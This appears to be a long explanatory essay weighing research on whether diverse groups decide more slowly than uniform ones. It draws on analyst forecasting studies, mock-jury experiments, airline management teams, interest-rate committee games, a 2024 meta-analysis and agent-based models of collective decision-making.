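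The American study of 50,000 reports also found that team forecasts were more accurate when members differed in experience, education and gender. But its finding about fresher forecasts came from comparing teams with individuals, so it doesn't show whether diverse teams forecast earlier or later than uniform ones.

Cause and effect are also hard to separate, a problem the brokerage office draft raises. A lead analyst who covers several companies may decide which colleagues help with which forecast. If the best analysts attract the widest choice of colleagues, their teams could be both diverse and accurate even if diversity did not improve their accuracy.

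### Diversity among colleagues in the same office

The office draft avoids part of this problem by measuring the ethnic diversity of an analyst's whole office, since no single analyst decides who works there. It covers 9,228 analysts in the United States from 2000 to 2007. An office's diversity score is 1 minus the sum of the squared shares of its ethnic groups, so an office with only one group scores 0. An office of four analysts, with two from one group and one each from two others, scores 1 − (0.25 + 0.0625 + 0.0625) = 0.625.

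Analysts in more diverse offices issued more accurate, timelier and more frequent forecasts. All three results were statistically significant, but with more than 240,000 observations even tiny differences can be. When an office's diversity was one standard deviation higher, its analysts' errors were smaller by about 0.9 per cent of the average error for the same company, their timeliness was about 0.03 standard deviations higher, and they issued about 0.11 more forecasts per company per year, or one extra every nine years. The office study therefore shows no sign of a delay and only a very small speed advantage.

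The pattern was stronger where colleagues' backgrounds were relevant to the company. The study covered companies with foreign subsidiaries and excluded analysts whose own family origins, judged by surname, matched the subsidiary's country. It compared offices where many colleagues had a matching origin with offices where few did. The link between diversity and timeliness was more than three times as strong in the offices with many matches, and diversity was significantly related to accuracy only in those offices. Asking a colleague about a foreign market may take a few minutes, and the analyst doesn't need the colleague to agree with the forecast.

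The draft uses 29 mergers between brokerages, which changed the mix of people in their offices, to better isolate the effect of diversity. Forecasts were more accurate and timelier where diversity rose by more than average. But a merger also changes much else about an office, including its size and resources.

Office size is a problem for the main result too. An office with one analyst always scores 0 for diversity, and an office with two can't score above 0.5, so diverse offices will tend to be larger. People in a large office have more colleagues to ask, whatever those colleagues' backgrounds. The study adjusts for the size of the whole brokerage but not the size of the office.

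The measure of ethnicity is also crude. Software grouped analysts by their names, putting 42 per cent in an English group and 17 per cent in a Celtic one. An office with one analyst called Smith and another called Murphy could therefore score 0.5, the same as an office with one English and one Japanese analyst. The software couldn't classify about 16 per cent of names, and the study treats the analysts with those names as a single ethnic group.

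Merkley, Michaely and Pacelli, in *Cultural Diversity on Wall Street*, studied all the analysts covering a company, who typically work for competing brokerages. The consensus forecast, which combines their separate forecasts, became more accurate when the analysts became more culturally diverse. Analysts at competing firms don't have to wait for each other before they publish, so their differences need not slow them down.

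### Why the studies disagree

Researchers do not agree on which forecasts come from teams. Luo and Zeng counted a forecast as a group's if the database listed more than one name. By that method, groups made up about 46 per cent of their yearly analyst records, compared with about 6 per cent in the American data from 1993 to 2005. But I/B/E/S, the standard American database, lists many teams under the lead analyst's name alone. Shen checked the names printed on the research reports and found that 57 per cent of forecasts came from teams. In the study of 50,000 reports, the figure was above 70 per cent.

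If most forecasts labelled "individual" really come from teams, the measured difference between teams and individuals shrinks. Suppose teams truly score 10 points higher than individuals, but 70 per cent of the forecasts labelled "individual" come from teams. The measured gap would then be only 3 points. Mislabelling can hide an advantage this way, but it can't by itself turn it into a disadvantage. For that to happen, the teams identified in the database would have to be unusual. They might, for example, consist of two senior analysts who both sign, while most teams have one senior analyst and several assistants.

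The period studied also matters. Brightbill (2024), in *Analyst teams and the assembly bonus*, identified teams from more than 17,000 reports published between 1994 and 2005, almost the same years as the American study that found teams less accurate. Brightbill found that teams were more accurate than individuals only in periods when one would expect an assembly bonus, a gain that members could not have achieved by working separately. Team size, how long members had worked together and how hard it was to combine their information all affected the quality of a team's forecasts. Two studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions by sampling different years or different kinds of team.

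Brokerages also choose when to use teams. Chen, Jia and Wang (2025), in *Individual or team analyst reports?*, examined Chinese reports from 2008 to 2021. Team reports were more common for routine corporate events and for companies that were clients of the brokerage, while individual reports were more common for non-routine events. An analyst who responds alone to a surprise may get a high timeliness score by publishing when few others have recently done so and rivals follow at once. A team that covers a scheduled announcement will probably publish at about the same time as everyone else. Teams could therefore look less timely because of the events they cover, even if they work just as fast.

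Within a team, different people may be responsible for accuracy and for timing. *When Do Associate Analysts Matter?* (Gao, Ji and Rozenbaum, 2018) separated the influence of lead analysts from that of the associates who work under them. Differences between associates explained more of the variation in accuracy than differences between lead analysts did, while the reverse was true for timeliness. If the lead analyst decides when to publish, the members don't have to agree first, so a team with varied associates may publish no later than one with similar associates.

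Studies disagree even within China and within the United States, so country alone doesn't explain the disagreement. Han and colleagues and the office study more likely reached different results because one looked at diversity within teams and the other at diversity among people who share an office. Team members have to produce a joint forecast, so a difference of opinion can delay it, while people who only share an office can take what is useful from their colleagues and ignore the rest. No study described here compares these two arrangements directly.

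### How quickly do tournament teams update?

Forecasting tournaments could provide a better test because they record when each person changes a forecast. In the tournament that Horowitz and colleagues analysed, forecasters could revise their answers as often as they liked until a question closed, and unrevised forecasts carried over to the next day. A researcher could therefore compare how many days diverse and uniform teams took to respond to the same news, but Horowitz and colleagues did not make that comparison.

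In the experiment closest to this question, Chen found that people revised their forecasts more often after seeing similar views than after seeing diverse ones. Each participant had nine chances to revise a prediction in the part of the tournament that Chen analysed. The result may reflect persuasion more than speed. When five people all give the same answer, someone with a different answer has a strong reason to reconsider, but if the five disagree with each other, it's unclear which way to move. Participants also made their first forecasts and any revisions within one survey, so the experiment doesn't measure how many days they would have taken to respond to news.

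## Are diverse juries, committees and management teams slower?

There is better evidence of a delay outside forecasting. In Sommers's experiment, diverse mock juries talked for longer than all-white ones but made fewer mistakes about the evidence. A study of American airlines found that those with diverse management teams were slower to act but did better overall in market share and profit. The best-known experiments on committees found no delay, but they compared groups with individuals, not diverse groups with homogeneous ones.

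### How diverse juries used the extra time

Sommers recruited 200 people in Michigan, most of them while they were on jury duty at a county courthouse. They watched a 30-minute video summary of a trial in which a Black man faced a charge of sexually assaulting two white victims. The prosecution relied on hair and semen samples that were consistent with the defendant's but not a definitive match. Sommers formed 29 six-person juries, 15 with four white and two Black members and 14 with only white members. Each jury had an hour to reach a unanimous verdict. Researchers watched recordings of the discussions and counted how many of 46 facts about the case each jury mentioned and how many mistakes its members made about the case.

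| Average per jury | Diverse juries | All-white juries |
|---|---|---|
| Length of discussion | 50.7 minutes | 38.5 minutes |
| Case facts mentioned | 30.5 | 25.9 |
| Inaccurate statements | 4.1 | 7.3 |
| Inaccurate statements that nobody corrected | 1.4 | 2.4 |

The 12-minute difference in length was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07), but it became significant (p = 0.03) once Sommers adjusted for how divided each jury was at the start. Closely divided juries usually take longer to agree, and the all-white juries began more evenly split, which should have made them slower. The adjusted result compares juries that started equally divided, while the 12 minutes is the difference in how long the juries actually took.

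The one-hour limit probably hid part of the delay. According to the paper's breakdown of outcomes, 7 of the 15 diverse juries ran out of time without agreeing, compared with 4 of the 14 all-white ones. (The paper's text gives the total as 12, not 11.) The averages count each of these juries as taking 60 minutes, however much longer it would have needed. Without them, the averages imply that the diverse juries that reached a verdict took about 43 minutes and the all-white ones about 30, so hung juries don't explain the whole gap. With so few juries, the difference in how often they ran out of time could easily be due to chance. If it is real, though, it may matter more than the extra minutes, because a diverse group with a deadline would be more likely to reach no decision.

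Longer discussions tend to cover more facts. The diverse juries raised new facts slightly more slowly than the all-white juries, at about 6.0 every ten minutes compared with 6.7. But length can't explain why they made fewer mistakes, because people who talk for longer have more chances to get something wrong. The diverse juries made about 0.8 inaccurate statements every ten minutes, compared with 1.9 for the all-white juries.

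Most of the improvement came from the white jurors. On average, each white juror was the first to raise 5.27 facts in a diverse jury but only 4.32 in an all-white one. Each Black juror raised 4.70. If the four white members of a diverse jury had raised only 4.32 facts each, the jury would have mentioned 26.7 facts instead of 30.5. So less than one of the 4.6 extra facts came from replacing two white jurors with two Black ones, and the rest came from white jurors contributing more. By the same calculation, about 60 per cent of the reduction in inaccurate statements came from white jurors making fewer of them.

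Before anyone spoke, 34 per cent of white jurors in diverse juries favoured a guilty verdict, compared with 51 per cent of those in all-white juries. So diverse juries can't have done better only because their Black members knew things that the others didn't, though people often explain the benefits of diversity that way. Sommers suggests that sitting with Black jurors reminded white jurors to guard against prejudice, which made them follow the trial more carefully, but the experiment did not measure this directly.

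The diverse juries may have spent some of the extra time on subjects that the all-white juries cut short. In all five all-white juries that mentioned racism, at least one member objected that it was irrelevant. This happened in only two of the nine diverse juries that mentioned it. Refusing to discuss a subject can save time, but it is efficient only if the subject doesn't matter to the case.

If Sommers's explanation is right, the benefit should be smaller when race has less to do with the case. *Jurors' cognitive depletion and performance during jury deliberation* (Peter-Hagene, 2019) varied the race of the defendant. Each six-person jury included two people secretly working with the researcher, either both white or both Black. Jurors in diverse juries discussed more facts than those in all-white juries when the defendant was Black, but there was no significant difference when the defendant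 was white.

Jurors in Peter-Hagene's diverse juries were also more mentally tired afterwards. Their tiredness was unrelated to how well they deliberated, so it did no visible harm in a single case. It might matter more to a group that judges several cases in a row.

### Better discussions and correct verdicts

Sommers measured how accurate juries were about the evidence, but a jury can remember every fact and still reach the wrong verdict. Only one of the 29 juries returned a guilty verdict, so Sommers could not usefully compare the verdicts of diverse and all-white juries.

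Researchers who don't know whether a defendant is guilty can still test juries' verdicts by showing some juries a strong case and others a weak one. Suppose one kind of jury convicts 70 per cent of the time when the case is strong and 20 per cent when it is weak, while another kind convicts 50 and 40 per cent of the time. The first kind responds more to the strength of the evidence.

*Diversity's Impact on the Quality of Deliberations* (Bergold, 2017) used this method and found no evidence that diversity made juries more sensitive to the strength of the case. Bergold and Margaret Kovera later published the research, and Bergold summarised it for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. In their first study, 433 Black and white members of the public formed juries of four to seven people. Both diverse and non-diverse juries gave verdicts that matched the strength of the evidence.

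The diverse juries did have better discussions. Their members more often analysed the evidence, for example by pointing out a discrepancy, instead of just repeating it. Bergold found that both minority and majority members made more high-quality contributions in diverse juries. In Sommers's experiment, too, the improvement did not come only from minority jurors.

Perhaps the verdicts didn't improve because every kind of jury could already tell the strong case from the weak one. Diversity might have made a difference with a closer pair of cases. Still, the result shows that a better discussion doesn't guarantee a better decision. If a homogeneous group would have reached the same verdict, any extra time a diverse group spends talking may improve its reasons without changing the outcome.

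Bergold and Kovera's second study suggests that the effect on discussion extends beyond race. They used a game with Monopoly money to make some of their 329 undergraduates feel temporarily wealthier and more powerful than others. Juries that mixed the two groups reasoned at a higher level than juries drawn from only one. The mixed juries were also more likely to acquit than juries of only the poorer, less powerful students, though this doesn't necessarily mean their verdicts were more accurate.

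### Management teams in the airline industry

Unlike a jury, which decides one case, a company's managers make decisions continually and in competition with other companies. In *The influence of top management team heterogeneity on firms' competitive moves*, Hambrick, Cho and Chen (1996) studied 32 American airlines over eight years. They measured how much each airline's top managers differed in functional background, education and time with the company. They then looked at the competitive actions each airline started itself and its responses to rivals' actions.

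Airlines with diverse management teams were more inclined to start something new, and both their actions and their responses to rivals tended to be substantial. But they were slower to act and to respond, and less likely to respond at all. Overall, diversity had a positive effect on changes in market share and profit.

Of all the research on real workplaces, this study comes closest to supporting the popular claim. It compares more and less diverse teams on both speed and results. But the results are commercial, and an airline can do well without judging the market more accurately than its rivals. It might gain by making bigger moves. Bigger moves may also take longer to prepare, since opening a new base takes more planning than cutting a fare. Diverse teams could therefore be slower because they choose bigger moves, not because their members take longer to agree.

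The lower rate of response also makes the delay harder to interpret. Suppose every airline's management team takes 2 days to respond to a rival's simple move and 12 days to respond to a complicated one. A homogeneous team that responds to eight simple moves and two complicated ones takes 4 days on average. A diverse team that ignores most of the simple moves and responds to two of each kind takes 7 days on average. The diverse team looks slower even though both teams respond equally fast to any given move. A fair comparison would have to use responses to moves of similar difficulty.

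Hambrick and colleagues only observed the airlines, so cause and effect are also uncertain. A successful airline may find it easier to recruit managers from varied backgrounds. If diversity does help, it may help only in industries where responding slowly does fairly little harm. A diverse team that made the same gains from bolder moves could still lose overall in a market where the first company to respond takes most of the customers.

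Reynolds and Lewis report the opposite in *Teams Solve Problems Faster When They're More Cognitively Diverse* (Harvard Business Review, 2017), where teams whose members differed more in how they think finished a timed exercise sooner. Their sample was small, so one unusually able or badly organised team could have strongly affected the result. This kind of exercise also mixes speed with accuracy. If a team must solve the problem to finish, mistakes add to its time, so a team that reasons better can finish sooner even if it spends longer discussing each step. A jury or a board can finish as soon as its members agree on an answer, even a wrong one.

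### Committees that set interest rates

Alan Blinder, a former vice chairman of the US Federal Reserve, had sat on the committee that sets American interest rates and thought committees tended to be slow to change course. Blinder and Morgan (2000), in *Are Two Heads Better Than One?*, tested this in two experiments, mostly with students at Princeton University. In each experiment, 20 groups of five students played a game both alone and as a group.

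The first game used a virtual urn that contained equal numbers of red and blue balls. At some point in the first ten draws, the mix changed to 70 per cent of one colour. Players watched the draws and had to say which colour had become more common. Their score was

S = 40 + 60C − L

where C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and L is the number of draws between the change and the answer. If the mix changed on the 8th draw and a player answered correctly after the 15th, L was 7 and the score was 93. Players who answered before the change also lost a point for each draw by which they were early. A correct answer was worth as much as 60 draws, so the game rewarded accuracy far more than speed.

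Groups waited for 6.60 draws on average and individuals for 6.40, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Groups were right 89.3 per cent of the time and individuals 84.3 per cent.

In the second game, players set the interest rate in a simulated economy for 20 quarters, trying to keep unemployment near 5 per cent and inflation near 2 per cent. At a random point in the first ten quarters, a lasting shift in demand moved the economy away from these targets, and random fluctuations made the shift hard to spot. Groups first changed the interest rate an average of 2.30 quarters after the shift, compared with 2.45 for individuals, and the difference was again not significant. The first change was in the wrong direction 9.5 per cent of the time for groups and 15.7 per cent for individuals.

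Blinder and Morgan had also expected groups to take longer if all five members had to agree. In the urn game, groups that needed unanimity answered slightly sooner than groups that needed a majority, after 6.34 draws compared with 6.85. In the interest-rate game they answered slightly later, but the difference was not significant. The rule made little difference because, under either one, once three or four students agreed, the others nearly always went along at once.

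All these figures are for decision lag, not deliberation time. Blinder and Morgan let players take as many minutes as they liked. They did not record the minutes systematically, but they write in a footnote that they are "quite certain that group decisions took longer on the clock". The experiments therefore don't show that groups deliberate as quickly as individuals.

Decision lag is a more useful measure than discussion time for a central bank. Suppose new economic figures arrive once a quarter. A committee that discusses them for three hours and a governor who considers them alone for one hour can both change the interest rate that afternoon. If the committee waits for another quarter's figures, the change comes three months later. When a group already has all its evidence, as a jury does at the end of a trial, only discussion time matters.

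The experiments also don't test diversity. All five members of a group saw the same figures, had the same goal and received the same score, so they had less to argue about than a committee of people with different information or priorities. Blinder and Morgan found no significant difference in lag between mostly male and mostly female groups, but this comparison doesn't separate mixed groups from single-sex ones. A group of five women and a group of three women and two men both count as mostly female.

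Blinder and Morgan (2007), in *Leadership in Groups*, came closer to testing diversity when they repeated the interest-rate game with 252 students at the University of California, Berkeley. Groups again made better decisions than individuals, and their lag was about the same, roughly 3.3 quarters. Groups of eight were no slower than groups of four, and appointing the best individual player as leader did not make a group significantly faster.

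This time Blinder and Morgan also measured how much the members of each group differed in skill, using the standard deviation of the scores they had earned when playing alone. This spread had almost no relationship with the group's score after allowing for the group's average skill, its size and the skill of its best player. Each extra point of spread was associated with a group score 0.02 points higher, with a standard error of 0.16. The analysis covers the quality of decisions, so it doesn't show whether groups with a wider range of skill were slower. Skill is also only one part of cognitive diversity, and this measure misses differences in method between players with the same score.

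### Do diverse teams catch up over time?

Mock juries and laboratory groups of students usually meet only once, but a diverse group might start badly because its members don't yet understand each other, and improve as they learn to work together. Watson, Kumar and Michaelsen (1993), in *Cultural Diversity's Impact on Interaction Process and Performance*, followed culturally diverse and homogeneous groups for 17 weeks. The homogeneous groups began with better scores for both performance and how well they worked together. Both kinds of group improved, and by week 17 they no longer differed overall in either respect, though the diverse groups were ahead on two measures of task performance.

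If diverse groups also need less time as they get used to each other, measuring a single meeting would exaggerate the delay. But Watson and colleagues' results are for performance, and a group can produce equally good work while still taking longer. The improvement may also depend on the kind of diversity. For *Time, Teams, and Task Performance*, Harrison, Gavin and colleagues collected four rounds of data from 144 student project teams. As members worked together more, demographic differences mattered less and psychological differences mattered more. If a team's members differ in both nationality and outlook, the differences in nationality might therefore cause less difficulty over time while the differences in outlook cause more.

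Larger reviews do not support a general rule that diverse teams catch up. Wallrich and colleagues describe a 2009 meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of earlier studies) that found almost the opposite of Watson and colleagues' pattern. In it, differences in sex, ethnicity and age had a more negative effect in long-lived teams than in short-lived ones. Wallrich and colleagues' own meta-analysis, with far more data, found that how long a team had existed made no substantial difference to the relationship between diversity and performance.

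### What the 2024 meta-analysis shows about speed

Wallrich and colleagues combined 2,638 results from their 615 reports, and searched for studies in 13 languages so they wouldn't rely only on research published in English. They decided in advance that a correlation would have to be at least 0.1 to be of practical interest, and their tests showed that all three averages were smaller than that. This is a stronger conclusion than failing to find an effect, because the evidence was enough to rule out an average relationship of practical importance by that standard.

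Even a correlation of 0.1 between diversity and performance would be little help in choosing between two teams. If both followed a normal distribution, the more diverse of two randomly chosen teams would perform better about 53 per cent of the time. As Persuasion points out, the results also contradict the claim that diversity inherently damages a team's cohesion and output.

Wallrich and colleagues looked for conditions that changed the relationship between diversity and performance, since an average near zero can hide larger effects in particular situations. The relationship was more positive when tasks were complex or called for creativity and innovation. Similarly, an older and much smaller meta-analysis that they describe found that homogeneous teams did better on simple tasks and diverse teams did better on difficult ones. However, few of the correlations were substantial, even under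 favourable conditions.

The relationship was also more positive in more individualistic cultures and in those where people are less accepting of unequal power. Han and colleagues' finding that Confucianism made diverse analyst teams less effective fits this pattern.

The relationship between diversity and performance did not differ substantially with how closely team members depended on one another. If diversity causes more trouble in teams whose members have to work together than in teams whose members can work separately, this does not show up clearly in measures of performance, though it could still affect how long teams take.

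The meta-analysis can't settle that question, because it has no separate category for decision time. Productivity comes closest, since a team that takes twice as long to do the same work is half as productive. But productivity can also fall because members put in less effort or have to redo work after making mistakes. A supervisor's overall rating is even harder to interpret, as it might combine credit for a good decision with annoyance that it was late. If diversity made decisions both better and slower, the two effects could partly cancel out in such a rating and leave a correlation close to zero.

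## Why would diversity slow a group down, and can it speed one up?

Diversity can slow a group down by giving its members more to tell each other, disagree about and misunderstand. Members may also trust each other less, or prepare more carefully. Some of the extra time makes the decision more accurate and some is wasted, but researchers can't separate the two if they record only how long a team took. They have therefore built mathematical models in which they can change one feature of a group at a time. In some of these models, diverse groups are faster as well as more accurate.

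### Where the extra time goes

Extra time can improve accuracy only if it might change the group's decision, as sharing information often can. Suppose three people must choose between options A and B, and every fact is equally important. All three know the same four facts in favour of A, and each also knows two facts in favour of B that the others don't. Each person sees four facts for A and two for B, so a quick vote would be unanimous for A. If they shared everything, they would have six facts for B and four for A, and would choose B. If all three knew the same two facts for B, they would choose A just as quickly, but discussion would not correct them because they would have no new facts to share.

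Psychologists call this situation a hidden profile. According to *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022), discussions tend to go over facts that everyone already has instead of those only one person knows. A diverse group can therefore talk for a long time without learning what it needs to know. Sharing specialist knowledge also takes time, and *Decision Efficiency and Knowledge Emergence Tradeoffs in Collectivistic Leadership* (2026) describes a basic trade-off between using a team's expertise and deciding efficiently.

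Resolving a disagreement can also expose a mistake, but only if the disagreement is about the evidence. Two reviewers might agree that an AI model has a 3 per cent chance of causing a certain harm but disagree about whether 3 per cent is acceptable. They may have to settle this before they can decide anything, but doing so won't make their estimate more accurate.

Misunderstanding between specialists slows a group down and brings little benefit. A biologist and a security engineer may both talk about a "vector" and mean different things. Sorting this out only gets them to where two people with a common vocabulary would have started. *Testimonial Norms*, which models the rules scientists use to decide whose word to accept, finds that the choice of rule matters only when scientists sometimes misunderstand each other. Without miscommunication, most of the rules lead to the truth at about the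 same speed.

Lower trust can lead members to check each other's claims, which takes time but is worthwhile if a claim turns out to be wrong. It can also lead them to ignore sound evidence because of who offered it, which makes the group less accurate and may also make it slower.

Sommers suggested that white jurors did better in diverse juries because they prepared more carefully. Extra preparation affects the schedule differently because reviewers can do it at the same time. If five reviewers each spend an extra hour reading on the same afternoon, the board does five more hours of work, but the review takes only one hour longer. The discussion may even be shorter because they are better prepared.

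### Watching others decide

The agents in Karamched and colleagues' model see each other's choices but never discuss their evidence. They choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. Each agent keeps a running total of its evidence, measured as the logarithm of the odds in favour of one option. The total starts at zero and tends to drift towards the right answer, but random noise pushes it up and down along the way. The agent makes its choice when the total reaches a threshold, θ, in either direction. An agent that decides alone is right with probability

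1 / (1 + e^−θ)

A cautious agent with a threshold of 1 is right 73 per cent of the time, compared with 62 per cent for a hasty one with a threshold of 0.5.

Agents also know each other's thresholds, so they can work out how much evidence led to the first choice. Each agent adds that amount to its own total, and any agent whose total now passes its threshold chooses immediately.

In a large group, some agent reaches its threshold by luck very early, when the others have learned almost nothing. If all the agents have the same threshold, everyone already leaning the same way follows the first agent's choice. Slightly more than half the group follows a right choice, and slightly less than half follows a wrong one. The remaining agents see how many followed, and in a large enough group even this small difference is strong evidence, so they all choose correctly.

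If the group contains a few hasty agents, one of them usually chooses first. Cautious agents know that the choice rests on little evidence, so almost none of them follow it. About half of the other hasty agents do, and the cautious agents can tell whether the first choice was right from exactly how many follow.

The table applies Karamched and colleagues' approximate formulas to groups of 15,000, the size they used in their main simulations.

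| Group | Time to first choice (all cautious = 100) | Agents who choose correctly |
|---|---|---|
| All cautious (θ = 1) | 100 | 88% |
| All hasty (θ = 0.5) | 25 | 82% |
| 10% hasty, 90% cautious | 33 | 98% |

The mixed group takes a third as long as the cautious one and is more accurate than either uniform group. Its first choice is wrong more often than the cautious group's, but a wrong choice misleads only about 5 per cent of its members.

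This result depends on agents knowing each other's thresholds. Karamched and colleagues also tried a version in which each agent assumes everyone else has the same threshold as it does. Cautious agents then give a hasty choice too much weight, and about half the whole group follows it. The mixed group is still fast, but by the same formulas its accuracy falls to about 82 per cent, no better than if everyone were hasty. Specialists from different fields could easily make this mistake, because a biologist may not know how much testing a security engineer does before calling a system safe.

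The agents' evidence must also be independent. If 20 reviewers have all read the same test report, seeing 11 of them approve a release adds little information beyond what is in the report. The model also assumes that agents draw correct conclusions from what they see, that everyone sees every choice immediately, and that nobody can reverse a choice.

The result is also hard to apply to a review board because boards are small. Karamched and colleagues give a formula for how many hasty agents are needed to correct the cautious ones after a wrong first choice. With the thresholds in the table, the formula gives about 480 for a group of 15,000 and 116 for a group of ten. It is meant for large groups, so the exact figure for ten means little, but ten people clearly can't produce a statistical signal that takes hundreds.

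*Indecision and accuracy under social information across groups sizes* studies groups of up to 100 agents that all have the same threshold. An agent alone takes 0.47 units of time on average, while agents in groups of ten take between 0.11 and 0.14. But in 45 per cent of groups of three, at least one agent is still undecided after seeing the first choice and how the others reacted to it. When the first choice is wrong, this happens in most groups of up to about 30.

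Undecided agents go back to collecting evidence, and the next to choose is less reliable than an agent working alone. In larger groups, it is right about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 73 per cent for a lone agent. The agents still waiting have all seen the same choices, so their totals are skewed in similar ways, and the most skewed total tends to reach a threshold first. In this model, a late decision doesn't indicate greater care. Because the agents are identical, the paper cannot show whether mixing hasty and cautious agents would leave fewer undecided.

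Seeing others choose helps in these models because agents treat a choice as evidence and give it the right weight. *Decision Dynamics in Groups with Interacting Members* (Caginalp and Doiron, 2017) models a cruder kind of influence, in which each choice pushes everyone else in the same direction by a fixed amount, regardless of the evidence behind it. An agent that wants the group to choose a particular option can then do best by lowering its own threshold and choosing early. It will be wrong more often but will influence others before they decide. A small, vocal part of a large group can sway the rest this way. So whether a hasty member helps or misleads the group depends on whether the others can tell how little that member knows.

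### Taking turns to share facts

Members of a real board see each other's votes and also explain their reasons. In Ethical Systems' *Diversity Is Not Enough*, Ravi Kudesia describes a simulation of this process. Teams of five agents choose between three options, one of which is correct. The agents take turns sharing one piece of information and voting until they agree on the correct answer, get stuck on a wrong one or reach an impasse. Kudesia and colleagues varied the number of pieces from 10 to 100, and the share of pieces that were each held by only one agent from 25 to 75 per cent.

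Teams in which agents held more unique information reached more accurate decisions in fewer turns, probably because each turn was more useful. Suppose five agents have 40 facts between them and each shares one of its facts at random. If 10 facts are unique, each agent knows two of them and the 30 that everyone knows, so the chance that the first fact it shares is new to the others is 2 in 32, or about 6 per cent. If 30 facts are unique, each agent knows six of them and the 10 that everyone knows, so the chance is 6 in 16, or about 38 per cent.

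The benefit of diversity did not depend on how agents chose which fact to share, but the trade-off between speed and accuracy did. Kudesia and colleagues compared four rules:

- **Agreement:** share the fact that best supports the option the previous speaker's fact supported.
- **Advocacy:** share the fact that best supports the option you prefer.
- **Disagreement:** share the fact that best counts against the option the previous speaker's fact supported.
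- **Random:** share any fact.

Agreement did badly on every measure. Random sharing was the most accurate because teams explored all the information, but it became extremely slow when there was a lot of it. Disagreement improved accuracy without slowing teams as much. These results suggest that a diverse team may be slow because of how it runs its discussion, and that arguing can save time if each objection brings in a relevant fact.

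Two features of the model favour diverse teams. First, making a team more diverse in the model changes who holds the information but not how much there is. A company that adds a biologist to a board of engineers also adds facts for the board to consider, which takes more turns. Second, Kudesia and colleagues measured speed as the number of turns a team took to reach the correct answer, which leaves out discussions that ended in a wrong answer or an impasse. A real board spends time on those too, since it can't know in advance which discussions will succeed.

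*Agent-based model of team decision-making in hidden profile situations*, in the Computational Model Library, accompanies a paper arguing that diverse teams can decide better when members talk more to people like themselves. Models of scientific research suggest why this might work, even if the purpose of a discussion is to pool what people know.

### When hearing less makes a group more accurate

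Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* gives an example of how sharing results can mislead a group. Four medical researchers can use an old treatment, whose success rate they know, or a new one that may be better or worse. They put the chance that the new treatment is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment they think is best, so only the last two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but by bad luck both tests come out slightly against it.

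If all four researchers see both results, their estimates fall to about 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them now uses the new treatment, so they don't collect the evidence that would correct the mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their estimate would still have been about 0.56, and they would have kept testing.

Zollman then simulated larger groups over many rounds. In a complete network, everyone sees everyone's results. In a cycle, researchers form a ring and see only their own and their two neighbours' results. Complete networks learned faster, but cycles were more likely to settle on the better treatment. A run of bad luck in a cycle discourages only a few people, so somebody usually keeps testing. Good results also spread slowly, so cycles take longer.

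The delay in this model comes from how researchers communicate, not from their backgrounds. Communication matters for diversity because differences of opinion last longer when people hear less from each other. Zollman (2009), in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*, found that giving researchers extreme initial beliefs also preserves a range of opinions, as limiting their information does. If a group has both features, the differences last too long and its members never come to agree.

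*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) showed that sparse communication helps only on difficult problems. In Zollman's simulations the old treatment worked 50 per cent of the time and the new one 50.1 per cent, so they were very hard to tell apart. Rosenstock and colleagues raised the new treatment's success rate for groups of ten researchers who each ran 1,000 trials a round. At 51 per cent, the sparsely connected cycle's advantage in reaching the right answer was less than 2 percentage points. At 52.5 per cent the advantage had vanished, but the cycle was still slower.

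The advantage also shrinks as groups grow. With 100 researchers and the original success rates, complete networks reached the right answer 99.12 per cent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. Cycles always reached it but took 1,977 rounds, about 99 times as long.

Sparse communication helps most when the group is small, data are scarce and the options are nearly equal. A review board is small and its tests may be inconclusive, so it could meet these conditions, though not if the tests give a clear answer. Rosenstock and colleagues say they do not know which real communities the model fits. They also suggest better protections than hiding results, such as requiring more data before a group settles on a theory.

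*Studying speed-accuracy trade-offs in best-of-n collective decision-making* (Reina, Njougouo and colleagues, 2023) finds a similar trade-off in a different model. Agents change their opinions in response to each other's votes, and vote more often when they favour a better option. Agents who count everyone's votes and join the majority agree quickly, but they may lock in an early mistake. Agents who copy one vote at random take longer, which gives the better option time to spread. Sparse networks are also more accurate in this model.

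Smaldino, Moser and colleagues argue in *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* that many methods of improving group decisions work by keeping different solutions under consideration until the group agrees. Their examples include sparse networks, people's reluctance to change and even errors in communication. Misunderstanding may therefore sometimes help by stopping a group from settling on an answer too soon, but it does so by accident and can block good ideas as easily as bad ones.

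There is also some evidence from people. Stafford's *When less (communication) is more (collective intelligence)* describes an experiment in which members of some groups saw each other's solutions only every third round. They still explored on their own but could copy a good solution when somebody found one.

### Trust and conformity between social groups

None of these models represents demographic diversity directly, but a later extension of Zollman's model does, by dividing the researchers into two social groups. Members of the two groups are equally competent and start with random beliefs, so any effect of diversity must come from how they treat each other.

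In the first simulation, researchers give less weight to results from the other group, even though both groups produce equally good data. A researcher who trusts the other group half as much as their own might treat its 20 trials as 10. When everyone could see everyone's results, moderate distrust made a group more likely to agree on the right answer than complete trust did. The researchers changed their minds less readily, so a run of bad luck was less likely to mislead all of them. Near-total distrust gave the worst results.

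Moderate distrust slowed complete networks only slightly. In a cycle, where information already travels slowly, it slowed the group further and improved accuracy little or not at all. So distrust can be useful in a group that shares everything but harmful in one that shares little. That is no reason for managers to encourage distrust, which in real teams can drive people away or stop them from cooperating.

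The second simulation adds pressure to conform. Simulated researchers weigh their own beliefs against how many members of their own social group chose each option. Outsiders dilute this pressure, so in a group split five and five it can reach only half the maximum possible in a uniform group of ten. Mixed groups did better than uniform ones when the desire to conform was weak, because researchers who privately disagreed were more willing to act on their beliefs. When the desire was strong, mixed groups did worse because the two sides settled on different options and stayed there, which would leave a board that needs agreement without a decision.

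The benefit follows partly from the assumption that outsiders reduce the pressure to conform, but experiments with people also provide some evidence of a benefit. Phillips, Liljenquist and Neale (2009) gave three students from the same fraternity or sorority five minutes to discuss a murder mystery before a newcomer joined them. Groups were more likely to identify the culprit if the newcomer came from a different fraternity or sorority. However, the groups with these outsiders were less confident in their answers and thought their discussions had gone less well. People on diverse boards may therefore think a discussion inefficient even when it has improved the decision.

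### Which assumptions create a delay

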